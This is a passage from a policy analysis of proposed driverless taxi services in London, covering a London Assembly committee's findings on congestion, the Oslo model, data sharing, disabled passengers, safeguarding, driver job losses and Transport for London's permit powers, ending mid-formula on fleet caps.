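The committee's worry has a precedent in San Francisco. Tumlin recalled in Mass Transit that Uber and Lyft also promised to reduce congestion and complement public transport when they arrived there. In later studies, the county's transportation authority attributed two-thirds of an increase in the city's traffic to the two companies.

Gregory Erhardt and colleagues reached their estimate by modelling the city's roads with and without ride-hailing. Average speeds fell by 13 per cent between 2010 and 2016, but by only 4 per cent in the model without Uber and Lyft, according to a 2019 Verge article that techyes reposted as *Uber lyft sf traffic congestion increase study*. Erhardt accepted that the services took some people to stations and reduced some car ownership, but found these benefits were too small to offset the extra traffic. The authority's own research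 found little effect in the west and south of the city, METRO Magazine reported.

This evidence is a decade old, covers cars with drivers, and relies on a modelled counterfactual. It is still the best available guide to what happens when an app makes car trips easier and nobody limits the number of cars. The direction of the effect should apply to robotaxis more reliably than its size.

### Thomas Ableman on safe cars and useful ones

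Thomas Ableman, TfL's former director of strategy and innovation, thought the debate had started with the wrong question. He told the committee on 9 June that everyone began by asking whether the cars were safe. "We therefore move away from the question of whether they are useful," he said, as quoted in *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse* (Visavadia, 2026).

The permit process supports his point, because only TfL, when deciding whether to give consent, can easily consider whether London needs the service at all. A service can be worth having for its customers and still leave the city worse off, because their fares do not compensate bus passengers delayed behind the cars. A company might cite passengers' willingness to pay as evidence of need, but that would not account for these delays.

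At best, Ableman said, commercial robotaxis would be another private hire fleet, but without a shortage of drivers to limit its size. Kumail Jaffer reported in the Enfield Dispatch that Ableman feared a cycle in which robotaxis take up space and delay buses, slower buses lead more people to drive, and the extra driving delays the buses again. Ableman expected companies to concentrate on the busiest places because the money is there. CILT's *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase delays and congestion* (2026) gave a similar account of his evidence.

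He did not think this was about to happen. He told members they had "more time than we think", because the technology was still too expensive for more than a limited number of cars. Rough arithmetic supports him. If each drove as far as Waymo's cars do in America, 100 cars would cover about 7 million miles a year, while London's traffic totals roughly 20 billion. Three thousand cars would add about 1 per cent if none of their miles replaced existing traffic. That is a serious increase when the Mayor wants traffic to fall, particularly if much of it is in central London, but it would take far more cars than any pilot. The risk comes when the cars become cheap, and a city that still had no rules by then would find it harder to introduce them.

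Glenn Lyons of UWE Bristol agreed that London should first define the problems it wanted the cars to solve. He was more pessimistic about its chances, saying London seemed to have "a gun to its head" because the Department for Transport controlled licensing.

### The Oslo model

Ableman offered Oslo as an alternative. Trials of self-driving vehicles began there in 2019. The vehicles carry the livery of Ruter, the Oslo region's public transport authority, and operate as part of its network. They take people from the areas with the weakest public transport to railway stations and bus hubs. According to Open Council Network, Nick Reed, another witness at the June hearing, described them as small vehicles linking low-density suburbs to the main network.

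Ableman's proposal differs from Waymo's or Uber's services mainly in that TfL would decide where the vehicles go. TfL would identify places where driverless vehicles would improve transport, then hire operators to serve them. This is similar to its bus system, in which TfL sets the routes and pays private companies to run them. A driverless service would still need an APS permit, but TfL could write its requirements on data, waiting areas and empty miles into the operator's contract. The contract would give TfL continuing control over the service, which its consent to a private company's permit does not.

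The effect on traffic could also be very different. A robotaxi that takes someone ten miles into central London generates about 17 miles of driving if 41 per cent of its mileage is empty. A two-mile ride to a suburban station, where the passenger catches a train, generates five miles even if 60 per cent is empty, mostly on quieter roads. The ride to the station reduces traffic if the passenger would otherwise have driven all the way, but adds five miles if they would have walked to the station or caught a bus.

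Several people supported trying this in outer London. Reed thought it could help in boroughs where the Mayor's target for walking, cycling and public transport is hardest to reach. Keith Prince, then representing Reform UK, suggested trials in Havering and Redbridge, where travel between suburbs is often difficult. Tom Bogdanowicz of the London Cycling Campaign opposed adding another form of private car but thought shared shuttle buses could be useful in outer London.

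The published accounts of the hearing contain no figures for the Oslo trial's passenger numbers, cost per trip or effect on car use, so the case for copying it rests on the logic of its design rather than on measured results. Ableman also mentioned that Oslo had achieved Vision Zero in some years, but a small trial could hardly explain the safety of a whole city's roads. Low density makes areas expensive to serve as well as hard to serve well by bus, and TfL would have to decide whether driverless vehicles were a better use of a subsidy than more frequent buses.

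### The committee's argument and the operators' reply

The committee adopted Ableman's framing. In a passage quoted by Wright, it rejected "just accepting" the operators' model and wrote that "London should be looking at the transport problems it is trying to solve" before considering what the technology could contribute. The report's chapter on the long term is about using driverless technology to address those problems and fitting it into the public transport network.

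This is a sensible order of questions for TfL's own spending. It is harder to apply to consent, because a private company pays for its own cars and the DVSA will ask TfL for a yes or no. TfL can turn the principle into a test, for example by asking an applicant which trips its service would replace and how it would affect bus times on its busiest streets.

Waymo and Freenow said on 24 June that they already had a reason to minimise empty miles because their businesses depended on keeping the cars busy, Open Council Network reported. They also argued that robotaxis could add to existing transport where demand was unmet. Danny O'Gorman of Freenow described a mixed fleet in which robotaxis would complement human drivers and perhaps fill gaps at peak times. Committee members asked whether this would inevitably mean more vehicles on the road.

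Companies have an incentive to limit empty mileage, since an empty mile uses electricity and earns nothing. But they also compete on how soon a car arrives, which requires spare cars spread around the city. Waymo has had the same incentive in California since 2023, yet its empty mileage per trip barely changed in the latest year. Using autonomous cars to fill gaps in public transport at peak times would help stranded passengers, but it would also add traffic when the roads are busiest.

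BusinessLDN (2026) made a broader case for autonomous vehicles, arguing that they could improve connectivity and productivity if London integrated them into its wider transport system. It and the committee agree on the need for integration but differ on whether a clear route to market should come first.

### Monitoring, data sharing and research

Wright reported that the committee recommended compulsory monitoring of empty miles and comprehensive data sharing. According to EconoTimes, it also recommended giving TfL the power to set fleet limits. The DVSA will already receive figures on empty miles, but TfL has no guarantee of seeing them in enough detail to use them.

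California's experience shows the risk of leaving this until later. Its public reports are heavily redacted because the companies claim confidentiality, and Abdelhalim had only monthly totals for the whole state, which did not show which streets the empty cars were on or when. When the state's regulator asked about cars that had stopped around the time of a power cut, Waymo first claimed the data was confidential. It then released the data voluntarily but reserved the right to withhold similar figures from its quarterly reports.

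Two of the committee's witnesses wanted companies to disclose more than traffic data. Jack Stilgoe of UCL said companies should not "mark their own homework" and should have to share data on near-misses as well as crashes. Reed spoke of a "massive asymmetry" between what the companies know and what regulators can see.

To assess congestion, TfL could ask for mileage in California's three categories, broken down by borough and hour, including trips to chargers and depots. It should look at empty miles per trip as well as the percentage of miles driven empty, because longer passenger trips can lower the percentage even if empty mileage stays the same. "Empty" has to mean without a passenger, since a driver is always aboard during supervised rides. TfL would also need the location and duration of every stop that blocked a lane.

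The most useful information would be how passengers would have travelled otherwise. The cars cannot record this, so TfL would have to ask passengers, ideally through an independent survey that puts the same questions to Uber customers for comparison. A pilot of 15 or even 100 cars is far too small to change average speeds across London, so a year without a visible rise in congestion would prove nothing. With a few thousand survey answers and the mileage data, TfL could estimate the effects of a much larger fleet.

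The committee also wants TfL to start researching a longer-term vision for the technology. London Assembly's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026) repeated this request in December, with a focus on public transport. A trial around a few outer London stations could provide the results that the case for Oslo lacks, provided TfL recorded how people reached those stations before the trial began.

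## Evidence on disabled passengers, safeguarding and drivers' jobs

Taxi and private hire drivers also help people find the car, lift bags and wheelchairs, notice when a passenger is ill and deal with trouble. A driverless service needs another way to do these things, and the drivers may need other work.

*Automated Passenger Services* (Knightley and Avis, 2024), written for the DfT, lists 66 tasks that bus, coach and private hire drivers do for passengers apart from driving. Knightley and Avis drew on published research, two round tables and ten interviews. They judged that a vehicle with no staff aboard could do 24 of the tasks fairly easily and another 21 with more work. Fifteen would be difficult, and six were impossible at the time. Several of the hardest tasks matter a lot in a taxi.

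| What the driver does | Possible replacement | Main problem | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps someone with crutches or another mobility aid get in and out | None found | Needs a person | Impossible |
| Checks that passengers are steady before moving off | Cabin cameras with AI | Balance varies from person to person | Impossible |
| Notices a fire, a fight or a sick passenger and stops | Few options found | Needs judgement | Impossible |
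| Secures a wheelchair | Automatic docking station and seat belt | Early in development | Difficult |
| Recognises a medical emergency | Cabin cameras with AI | Some emergencies are hard to see | Difficult |
| Loads luggage | Humanoid robot | Lifting capacity, theft and vandalism | Difficult |

These ratings are partly a matter of opinion, as Knightley and Avis acknowledge, and they ignore cost and public acceptance. They also date from the first half of 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then, which should help with noticing things. But 12 of the 21 hardest tasks involve doing something, such as enforcing a rule or lifting a bag, and physical tasks like lifting require more than better software.

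### Getting into the car

Every black cab in London must be able to carry a passenger in a wheelchair, but private hire cars do not have to, and few can. The London Assembly Transport Committee found that the autonomous vehicles on trial were not wheelchair accessible, and that under the current proposal they would have no driver to help older or disabled people get in safely.

| | Black cab | Ordinary private hire car | Cars on trial, once driverless |
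|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a passenger seated in a wheelchair | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Has someone to help with boarding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has a driver who might wrongly refuse a guide dog | Yes | Yes | No |

A wheelchair user who can move to a car seat, and whose wheelchair folds, can take an ordinary Uber if the driver puts the chair in the boot. A robotaxi would serve them less well, because they would have to lift the chair themselves or bring a companion. Someone who has to stay in a heavy powered wheelchair can use neither car and depends on black cabs or a specially adapted vehicle.

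The Equality Act 2010 requires taxi and private hire drivers to help disabled passengers and carry assistance dogs. With no driver, nobody in the car owes those duties. Passengers would have to rely on the Equality Act's general ban on discrimination and on the conditions in the company's permit. The Automated Vehicles Act does not require those conditions to include a wheelchair-accessible car.

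Navi Sunnia of Transport for All, which campaigns for accessible transport, and Rebecca Posner of the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers (RiDC) gave evidence at the committee's hearing on 24 June. They said disabled people would benefit only if companies designed both the cars and the service around their needs from the start. According to Open Council Network, they asked for automatic ramps, handholds within reach and points for securing mobility aids. They accepted that some disabled people could become more independent, but warned that nobody would be there to help them get in and out.

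As well as having a ramp, the car would have to secure the wheelchair, because a loose one can injure its user and anyone else in the car. It would also have to confirm that the wheelchair was secure in a way the passenger could understand. Knightley and Avis thought a docking station with an automatic seat belt was the most promising option for someone travelling alone.

Waymo and Wayve adapt ordinary production cars, which makes it difficult for them to design for access from the start. Baidu may find it easier to add a ramp to its purpose-built RT6, but removing the steering wheel and driver's seat to free up space would probably breach British approval rules.

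Posner told the committee that some operators were consulting a varied group of users, but that there was no agreed standard for doing this well. The committee also heard that TfL had had little contact with disability groups about the cars. TfL could easily fix this while it is still drafting its guidance, but doing so afterwards would be much harder.

A company could also offer a mixed service, with robotaxis for most passengers and a car with a driver for anyone who needs one. Freenow could adapt its planned mixed fleet to do this. This would be fair only if the accessible car arrived about as quickly as a robotaxi and cost no more. TfL could ask every applicant to publish waiting times for both kinds of car.

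Robotaxis could make London less accessible even for people who never use them. Hina Bokhari, a committee member, warned of a "massive threat" to the black cab trade, which has to meet strict accessibility standards. TaxiPoint reported that she also mentioned claims that some operators abroad carried wheelchair users for free. Seb Dance, the Deputy Mayor for Transport, replied that the Mayor's AI task force would look at the risks and opportunities, and that the opportunities "as yet remain unproven".

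Free rides would help wheelchair users if they could get into the cars. The greater danger is that robotaxis take the easy fares that keep black cabs in business. The number of black cab drivers fell by about a third in the decade to 2024, before any robotaxi arrived. If many more left, wheelchair users would lose the only cars for hire in London that are always accessible to them.

### What blind and other disabled passengers could gain

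Some blind people are enthusiastic about autonomous cars. Robin Spinks, head of inclusive design at the Royal National Institute of Blind People, said a ride in a Waymo car fulfilled a dream of travelling independently. Waymo published his account before its planned London launch, so it is promotional, but Spinks is well qualified to judge the experience. One accompanied visit cannot show how often a blind passenger would manage alone, for example on a wet night with the car waiting across the road.

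The clearest gain is for people with guide dogs, because some taxi drivers unlawfully refuse to take the dogs. Rensa Gaunt of Inclusion London, a disabled people's organisation, told Giles (2026), in *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*, that removing this risk was "an exciting prospect". Rua-Mae Williams, who studies technology and disability at Purdue University in Indiana, had seen drivers turn away even wheelchair users who could fold their own chairs and move to a seat. Comparing robotaxis with an ideal driver therefore makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

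Passengers could still have trouble travelling with guide dogs in robotaxis. Williams questioned whether companies would have systems to guarantee that guide dogs were accepted. Knightley and Avis suggested that passengers could scan a card to show that an animal was an assistance dog. This would avoid an argument at the kerb, but blind passengers would have another item to find and scan.

Gaunt also worried about losing help with finding the taxi, carrying luggage and using a ramp, and said train operators had already removed staff to save money. Finding the car is a particular problem for blind passengers. An app can guide them, but a government participant told Knightley and Avis that smartphone ownership was generally low among disabled people, particularly people with learning disabilities. To serve people without smartphones, a company would need to take bookings by phone and have staff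 who can give passengers spoken directions to the car door.

TfL has said new services must work for blind and partially sighted people, according to TaxiPoint's *TfL insists autonomous vehicle rules must protect blind and partially sighted passengers*. TfL has also said the effects on accessibility still need assessing. It could assess them directly by asking disabled Londoners with a range of needs to book and complete trips without help, then recording how many succeeded and which step stopped the others.

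Campaigners such as Williams object more broadly that companies and their supporters answer criticism by saying the technology will rescue disabled people, when the real problem is inaccessible public transport. Williams accepted that some people would still need a car for the first or last part of a journey. The objection is a good reason not to spend public money on robotaxis before lifts and ramps, but a weaker reason to refuse a private service, because the company would be unlikely to spend the same money on a station lift.

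Disabled people outside the cars also have reason for concern. Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer, told Giles that autonomous systems often mistook wheelchairs for bicycles. A car that made this mistake could misjudge a wheelchair's speed or path. Wilk did not say which companies' systems did this, so TfL would need to ask each applicant for its test results.

### Medical emergencies, assault and coercion

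The committee said it had heard no convincing proposals for protecting passengers during a medical emergency, an assault or coercion. In each case, someone has to notice the problem, decide what the car should do and send help. Cabin cameras, remote staff and the ability to stop the car are useful in all three cases, but to very different degrees.

#### A medical emergency

This is probably the easiest to plan for. A passenger who is still alert can call for help, and remote staff can speak to them, give an ambulance the car's exact location and send the car somewhere the crew can reach.

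Helping a passenger is harder if they have collapsed. Cameras with AI could recognise some emergencies, stop the car and alert the emergency services, but Knightley and Avis warned that they might miss less obvious ones. A passenger who has had a stroke can look asleep, and a driver would try to wake them. Remote staff could speak through the car's loudspeaker and treat silence as an emergency, but they could not check for a pulse or put someone in the recovery position.

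False alarms would be another difficulty. Waymo's American cars each provide about 167 rides a week, so a London fleet of 100 might provide 16,700. If the cameras wrongly reported an emergency on one ride in 1,000, and a real one happened on one ride in 100,000, staff would get about 17 false alarms a week and a real emergency about once every six weeks. Both rates are hypothetical, but real emergencies are rare enough that even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms. Staff may get used to dismissing alarms and dismiss a real one.

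TfL could therefore ask for both the share of staged emergencies that the system notices and the time before a person responds. A company that reported only the first could score well by raising the alarm constantly.

#### An assault

Robotaxi passengers are not at risk of assault by a driver, but they still face danger from companions, people outside the car and, in a shared car, strangers.

Cameras may deter an attacker and can provide evidence afterwards. Knightley and Avis thought technology could, with more work, replace the driver as a visible figure of authority. They were more doubtful about enforcement, because people can ignore an automated message. Remote staff can warn an attacker and call the police, but they cannot step in, and an attacker can cover the camera.

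Stopping the car is sometimes the wrong response to a threat. If a companion is attacking a passenger, the car should probably stop somewhere busy and well lit and unlock the doors. If the threat is outside, it should keep moving. Knightley and Avis listed six tasks that no system could then do, including recognising a dangerous place to stop, such as one where a fight has broken out.

A person can also trap a robotaxi by standing in front of it. Wolmar expects Londoners to do this as a prank, or to put traffic cones on the cars' roof equipment. Blocking a car would be much more serious with a frightened passenger inside. A driver might be able to reverse away, but remote staff are not allowed to drive the car during the pilots, so the passenger's escape could depend on whether the automated system can get the car out.

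Shared rides make safeguarding harder because they put strangers together in a small car with nobody in charge. If TfL encourages sharing to reduce congestion, it will need stronger safeguards for shared rides than for private trips.

#### Coercion

Cameras are least useful for detecting coercion, because a coerced passenger may sit quietly and say that everything is fine. The passenger might be a teenager whom an adult is taking somewhere to exploit, or a woman whose partner booked the car and is tracking her journey. An attentive driver might notice that one person answers every question or that a child seems frightened. Removing drivers therefore removes a real safeguard, but its value is hard to measure because many drivers would notice nothing.

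The company's app could make matters worse if the abuser holds the account. They may be able to see the route and change the destination, and the company would treat them as its customer. A convincing plan would give the passenger a discreet way to ask for help and let staff change the destination without telling the account holder. Staff would also need training to recognise coercion and a way to report concerns to the police even if the passenger had not complained.

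The committee wants TfL's guidance to require clear plans for passenger safety and accessibility. A useful safeguarding plan would set out what happens, minute by minute, in each of these situations and who makes each decision. A promise that remote staff are always available does not include most of that detail.

### The privacy cost of replacing a driver with cameras

A driver can watch passengers without recording them, but a camera used to detect illness or violence has to film everyone, including the great majority who never need help. It may also collect sensitive information about passengers' health, companions and where they go.

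Open Council Network reported that operators assured the committee they would comply with data protection law, anonymise data where possible and delete it soon. These commitments are sensible, but they conflict with safeguarding. An attacker may not be identifiable if faces are blurred, and the company may have deleted the recording by the time someone feels able to report an assault.

One compromise would be to keep encrypted recordings for a fixed period and let staff open them only after an alarm, a complaint or a lawful request from the police. Staff could watch the cabin live only if the passenger asked for help or the system detected an emergency, and the company would log every viewing. TfL could ask for these details before it consents. They matter because few Londoners in the committee's survey trusted the companies with personal data.

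Cameras could also exclude disabled people. Knightley and Avis considered cars that would keep their doors shut if they detected dangerous behaviour, and pointed out that an unsteady walk or slurred speech can be signs of disability rather than drink. Drivers make this mistake too, but the same software would make it across a whole fleet, and the passenger would have to try to explain from the pavement to someone in a control room.

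### How many drivers could lose work

London has about 121,000 licensed taxi and private hire drivers, nearly nine in ten of them in private hire. Some drive part time and others don't use their licence much, so the number of full-time drivers is lower.

Caroline Russell wrote in her foreword to the committee's report that private hire drivers had told it they were "desperately worried for their livelihoods". The operators replied on 24 June that robotaxis would at first add to the supply of cars and would create jobs in areas such as fleet maintenance and remote support. Committee members doubted that these jobs would make up for lost driving jobs in the longer term.

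Their doubt is reasonable, because much of a robotaxi's commercial appeal is that the company does not pay a driver for every hour on the road. If each car needed as many hours of cleaning, charging, repair and remote support as it saved in driving, much of that appeal would disappear. The new jobs could therefore replace the old ones only if lower fares led to far more trips, which would add to traffic.

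Wayve's supervised cars do not show how driverless cars would affect jobs, since each one still needs a licensed driver. Waymo's cars in America each provide 167 rides a week. If other driverless cars did the same, and a full-time driver makes 60 trips a week (an assumed figure), a rough estimate is that each car would do the work of nearly three drivers.

| Driverless fleet | Rides a week | Full-time drivers' work replaced if every ride came from them | If half did |
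|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cars | 2,500 | about 42 | about 21 |
| 100 cars | 16,700 | about 280 | about 140 |
| 3,000 cars | 500,000 | about 8,300 | about 4,200 |

A pilot would therefore have little effect on the trade as a whole, but a fleet the size of Waymo's in America could replace the work of several thousand people. Wright said autonomous vehicles would "potentially" put thousands of private hire drivers out of work, which is consistent with the larger fleet but not with the pilots.

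Drivers who get their work through an app would probably wait longer between bookings, and many would earn a little less before anyone left the trade. The first to notice would probably be drivers who rely on busy central areas, where the former TfL director Thomas Ableman expects the companies to concentrate.

Evidence from the early stages of America's robotaxi rollout is somewhat reassuring for drivers. In YipitData's small sample, customers who started using Waymo reduced their Uber use only slightly more than those who did not, so Waymo seems to have taken very few of these customers' trips from Uber drivers. But YipitData did not measure drivers' earnings, and fares could still fall if a larger robotaxi fleet competed on price.

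The two main objections to robotaxis, that they add traffic and that they threaten drivers' jobs, are also in some tension. The more rides robotaxis take from Uber drivers, the more jobs they threaten but the less traffic they add. TfL cannot expect a company to avoid both problems completely, so it will have to decide how much weight to give each.

### The government's estimate of 38,000 new jobs

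Heidi Alexander, the Transport Secretary, gave a much more optimistic figure, saying driverless cars would create 38,000 jobs by the middle of the next decade. Wolmar traced the number to a "hapless consultancy report" and objected that she had not explained how those jobs would be created when thousands of drivers would surely lose theirs.

The government has quoted the jobs estimate alongside an estimate that the industry could be worth about £42 billion to Britain by 2035. The £42 billion matches a forecast in Knightley and Avis that worldwide sales of connected and autonomous vehicles will reach £650 billion in 2035, with the British market accounting for 6.4 per cent, or £41.7 billion. The jobs estimate seems likely to come from the same forecast. If so, it depends on how quickly people and businesses buy the technology and how much of the work is done in Britain.

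The forecast also covers much more than robotaxis. Wayve could create well-paid engineering jobs in London by selling its software to carmakers worldwide, even if TfL never consented to any driverless taxis. The forecast of 38,000 jobs is therefore a poor argument for any particular robotaxi service, although a successful launch in London might help a British company win customers elsewhere.

London gained almost 41,000 licensed private hire drivers between 2013/14 and 2024/25, more than all the jobs ministers expect the new industry to create nationally. A licence is not the same as a full-time job, but the expected jobs would still fall far short of making up for a large loss of driving work. Drivers who lose work also may not get the new jobs, because they cannot easily become software engineers.

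### A fair transition for drivers

The committee wants TfL to seek a fair transition for the private hire trade and funding to support it. The GMB, a union that represents private hire drivers, welcomed the recommendation for what it called a "just transition plan". In GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*, Matthew Wright, a GMB regional organiser, said retraining and redeployment would be essential if autonomous vehicles became more widely available.

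The union wants the DfT and TfL to start work on the plan before driverless services begin. This is sensible, because most private hire drivers would not receive redundancy pay if bookings stopped coming in, and many would still have to pay for a car. Starting early would also give TfL time to record drivers' normal hours and earnings. Without those figures, it would struggle to tell whether robotaxis or something else had caused a later fall in either.

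Elly Baker, the committee's deputy chair and Labour's transport spokesperson in the Assembly, said London "must not be afraid to say no to robocabs" if it could not make sure they met everyone's needs. This went further than the statement from the GMB union, which did not call for a ban.

It is less clear who would pay for a transition. One possibility raised at the 24 June hearing was for operators to contribute to a retraining fund. The permit scheme gives TfL no power to charge them a levy, so TfL would have to negotiate contributions before consenting or ask the government for help.

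A small levy on rides would provide little support for displaced drivers. At 10p a ride, a fleet of 100 cars would raise about £87,000 a year. A fleet of 3,000 would raise £2.6 million, or roughly £310 for each of the 8,300 full-time drivers whose work it could replace. At £1 a ride, the larger fleet would raise about £3,100 per driver, which might pay for a training course but would not replace a driver's income for long.

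Some experienced drivers could stay in work by moving to jobs that robotaxis do badly. The GMB said disabled passengers often relied on its members for "assistance and reassurance only a human driver can provide". The union has an interest in saying so, and some drivers refuse to carry guide dogs. But Knightley and Avis found no substitute for a person who helps someone on crutches into a car. A company with both robotaxis and human-driven cars could pay trained drivers to carry passengers who need that help, in wheelchair-accessible cars. TfL could ask applicants to include this in their accessibility plans.

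## The October verdict and the case for giving TfL the permit power

The London Assembly Transport Committee "has not currently heard sufficient evidence to persuade it" that London should welcome robotaxis, Wright reported. The word "currently" leaves the committee free to change its mind, and a city can permit a service without welcoming it. The wording also puts the burden on supporters to show that London would benefit.

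In its summary, the London Assembly Transport Committee said it had found "considerable uncertainty" about many of the claimed benefits and how well they fitted the Mayor's targets. That fairly describes the evidence on traffic and disabled access. It is less fair on safety, because Waymo has a strong record on injuries in America, although neither of the other two ventures has published anything comparable.

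### How the verdict differs from a ban

One drivers' union, the IWGB, did call for a ban. In its petition *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026), it demanded that the Mayor and TfL stop the rollout, and praised New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, for stopping it there. Elly Baker, the committee's deputy chair, wanted London to understand the effects on congestion and safety before agreeing to anything, and to be ready to refuse.

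The longest part of the committee's report covers what TfL should consider when a company asks for consent, which would be pointless if TfL refused every application. A policy of blanket refusal would also invite a legal challenge, because English courts expect a public body with discretion to consider each case. And the committee's verdict would be a weak reason to reject a company that had submitted plenty of its own evidence.

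The verdict has a circular problem. The committee doubts that American results apply to London, but the best way to find out is to run driverless cars there, which needs TfL's consent. Supervised rides can supply some of the missing evidence, such as how often drivers have to take over, but not how a passenger copes alone in the car. A small, well-monitored pilot would therefore be consistent with the verdict, even though Caroline Russell, the committee's chair, said in August that she did not expect TfL to consent to driverless operation yet.

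### One decision, and no formal role afterwards

The argument for giving TfL the permit power rests largely on what Christina Calderato, TfL's director of strategy, told the committee on 14 July. TfL does not issue the permit, and she said it lacked "a formal role where we could put conditions on a permit". Wright also quoted her as saying that TfL would have "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street".

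Calderato slightly understated TfL's position, because the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) must ask TfL for consent again if a company wants to change its permit, for instance to run more cars. But TfL cannot reopen the question itself. If a fleet of 50 cars causes problems and the company doesn't ask to change its permit, TfL may never get to decide again.

Before the report came out, Russell complained that the government had "stepped in on London's devolved powers", according to Jaffer's *Give TfL full control over driverless taxi trials, ministers urged*. The Department for Transport (DfT) replied that no permit could be issued in London without TfL's consent, and that Parliament had fully scrutinised the Act that set this up. Both are partly right, as a comparison with private hire shows.

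| What TfL can do | Private hire | Robotaxis now | Robotaxis if TfL issued the permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse because London already has too many cars | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attach its own conditions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suspend or withdraw permission | Yes | No | Yes |

TfL has to license a private hire operator that meets the legal requirements, however crowded the roads are, but it can refuse a robotaxi company for almost any relevant reason. So TfL has more power over robotaxis than over Uber before a service starts, and much less once the service is running.

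The committee wrote that the permit power should be "transferred back to TfL". The 2024 Act created this power, and TfL never had it. TfL did lose its ordinary private hire control over any service with a permit, and "back" makes sense only if the committee meant that control.

Passenger permits also don't cover deliveries. Andy Lord, TfL's Commissioner, pointed out that companies could use driverless vehicles to deliver shopping and food without TfL's approval, Jaffer reported. Moving the permit power to TfL would not stop delivery vans from blocking bus lanes, where they delay as many people as robotaxis do.

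### What TfL could secure before it consents

Under the DfT's guidance in *Automated passenger service permits*, TfL can bargain only before the DVSA makes its formal request. It might say, for instance, that it will refuse unless the company cuts its fleet or shares its data. It is harder to say what happens if the company later breaks its promise.

Suppose a company wants to run 100 cars and promises TfL that no more than 40 per cent of their miles will be empty. A year later the figure is 50 per cent. TfL's options depend on where the company made the promise.

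| Where the company made the promise | Who can act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In talks with TfL | Nobody, formally | TfL can only hold it against the company the next time it needs consent |
| In its application, and the DVSA then made it a permit condition | The DVSA | TfL has to persuade the DVSA to act |
| In a separate contract with TfL | Possibly TfL, through the courts | Slow, and nobody has tested whether TfL may make consent depend on a contract |

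A permit condition is probably the most useful, because the DVSA can suspend or withdraw the permit if the operator breaches it. TfL cannot write the condition itself, but before deciding on consent it could ask to see the conditions the DVSA intends to set, and refuse if its main demands are missing. The timing allows for this, because the DVSA requests consent only when it is content for the application to proceed, and the DfT expects that the DVSA may talk informally to the authority beforehand. The DVSA would have to cooperate, though, and if it did not, TfL could respond only by refusing the whole service.

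Some promises are also much easier to enforce than others. Anyone can count cars or check whether they run after midnight. A promise to "minimise" empty miles is very hard to enforce, because the company can always say it tried. Even the 40 per cent limit needs a definition of an empty mile, a period over which to measure it and figures that TfL can check.

#### TfL's guidance

TfL could avoid some bargaining by publishing what it wants. Wright suggested that its guidance for applicants may cover the number of cars and where they operate. TfL sources had told Jaffer that they were already talking to several potential operators and would set out guidance shortly, but in October the committee still had no date for it.

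Published guidance would let all three ventures work to the same terms, and TfL could more easily defend a refusal based on criteria it had already announced. But a company that met every criterion would have a stronger complaint if TfL still refused. TfL should therefore avoid a simple checklist and explain how it would weigh, for example, a very good accessibility plan against a large number of empty miles. It could also announce that it will normally consent only to small fleets at first and will judge requests for more cars on the results.

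TfL could enforce the guidance only through its veto, so the guidance would matter most to companies that still need TfL's approval.

#### Waymo's offer

Waymo appears to accept this. In its "Vision for London", published in September, the company wrote that it was "ready to work with London to earn its consent", as Wright noted. The document also includes the aim of opening travel to all, which Waymo cited when it described its plans for an accessibility network that will work with member organisations.

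The offer is worth taking seriously because Waymo has good commercial reasons to keep its word at first. A company with 100 cars that hopes to run several thousand needs TfL's consent for each expansion, and breaking a promise early could put that consent at risk. The incentive weakens once the fleet reaches the size the company wants, which is also when its effects on London are largest. TfL could test the offer by asking Waymo to include specific commitments, with numbers and dates, in its permit application.

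### A second step that probably needs a new law

The London Assembly Transport Committee recommended that, for now, TfL use its single decision strictly and consider each application "very carefully". Once the full regulations under the Act take effect, the government should authorise TfL to issue and withdraw permits and to set fleet limits, EconoTimes reported. The government plans to bring those regulations into effect in the second half of 2027.

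This timing makes sense for a reason that has little to do with the Assembly's complaint about devolution. During the pilots, the permit holder's duties include updating software and maintaining the cars, which a national agency is better placed to check. After full implementation, other licensed companies will be responsible for the driving system and for dealing with problems on the road. The DfT expects permits to concentrate in the long term on matters such as safeguarding, accessibility and punctuality, according to *Automated passenger service permits*. TfL already deals with all three on buses and in private hire. The permit will therefore cover more local matters in 2027, even if ministers keep the power to grant it.

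The legal route is harder. The pilot stage is interim but the permits are not, although EconoTimes reported that the committee described the present permit system as an interim arrangement for small trials. Part 5 of the Act has no provision for handing the permits to TfL, so new regulations would probably not be enough and Parliament would have to amend the Act. The committee published its report about nine to fourteen months before the planned date, which is a short time to persuade ministers, secure a parliamentary slot for a bill and train the TfL staff who would run the system.

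Wright thought the argument should appeal to Andy Burnham, who has replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and has long supported devolution. Burnham's team also seemed uneasy about the pace of the rollout, whereas Starmer's government had been enthusiastic.

If the law does not change in time, ministers could still give TfL more influence after launch than it has now. The DVSA could agree to turn TfL's main terms into permit conditions, share its data and answer TfL's complaints within a fixed number of days, although TfL could not enforce the agreement.

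### Capping robotaxis and private hire cars

A year before it requested a fleet cap, the committee, then chaired by Baker, asked the government to let TfL cap the number of private hire vehicles (London Assembly, *Cap vehicle numbers to support taxi and private hire industry*, 2025). The committee wanted the law changed by the end of the 2025–26 session of Parliament. TfL still had no such power when it licensed Wayve's cars in August 2026.

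The committee presented the 2025 cap mainly as a way to help drivers, who were competing with a growing number of others. A cap on robotaxis would also protect drivers' work, but the argument about congestion is more prominent this time.

London would need both caps to control the total number of cars for hire. Robotaxis with permits fall outside private hire law, so a cap on private hire alone would not apply to them. It might even increase their number, since a company that could not add drivers would have more reason to add driverless cars.

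A robotaxi cap would be easier to enforce in one respect, because consent from another council would not let a company's cars work in London. Drivers could avoid a London cap by getting their licence elsewhere, so in 2025 the committee also asked ministers to stop cross-border hiring, in which cars licensed by other councils work in London.

The right number is much harder to settle. One approach is to start from the most extra traffic London would accept:

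maximum fleet = acceptable extra miles ÷ miles per car

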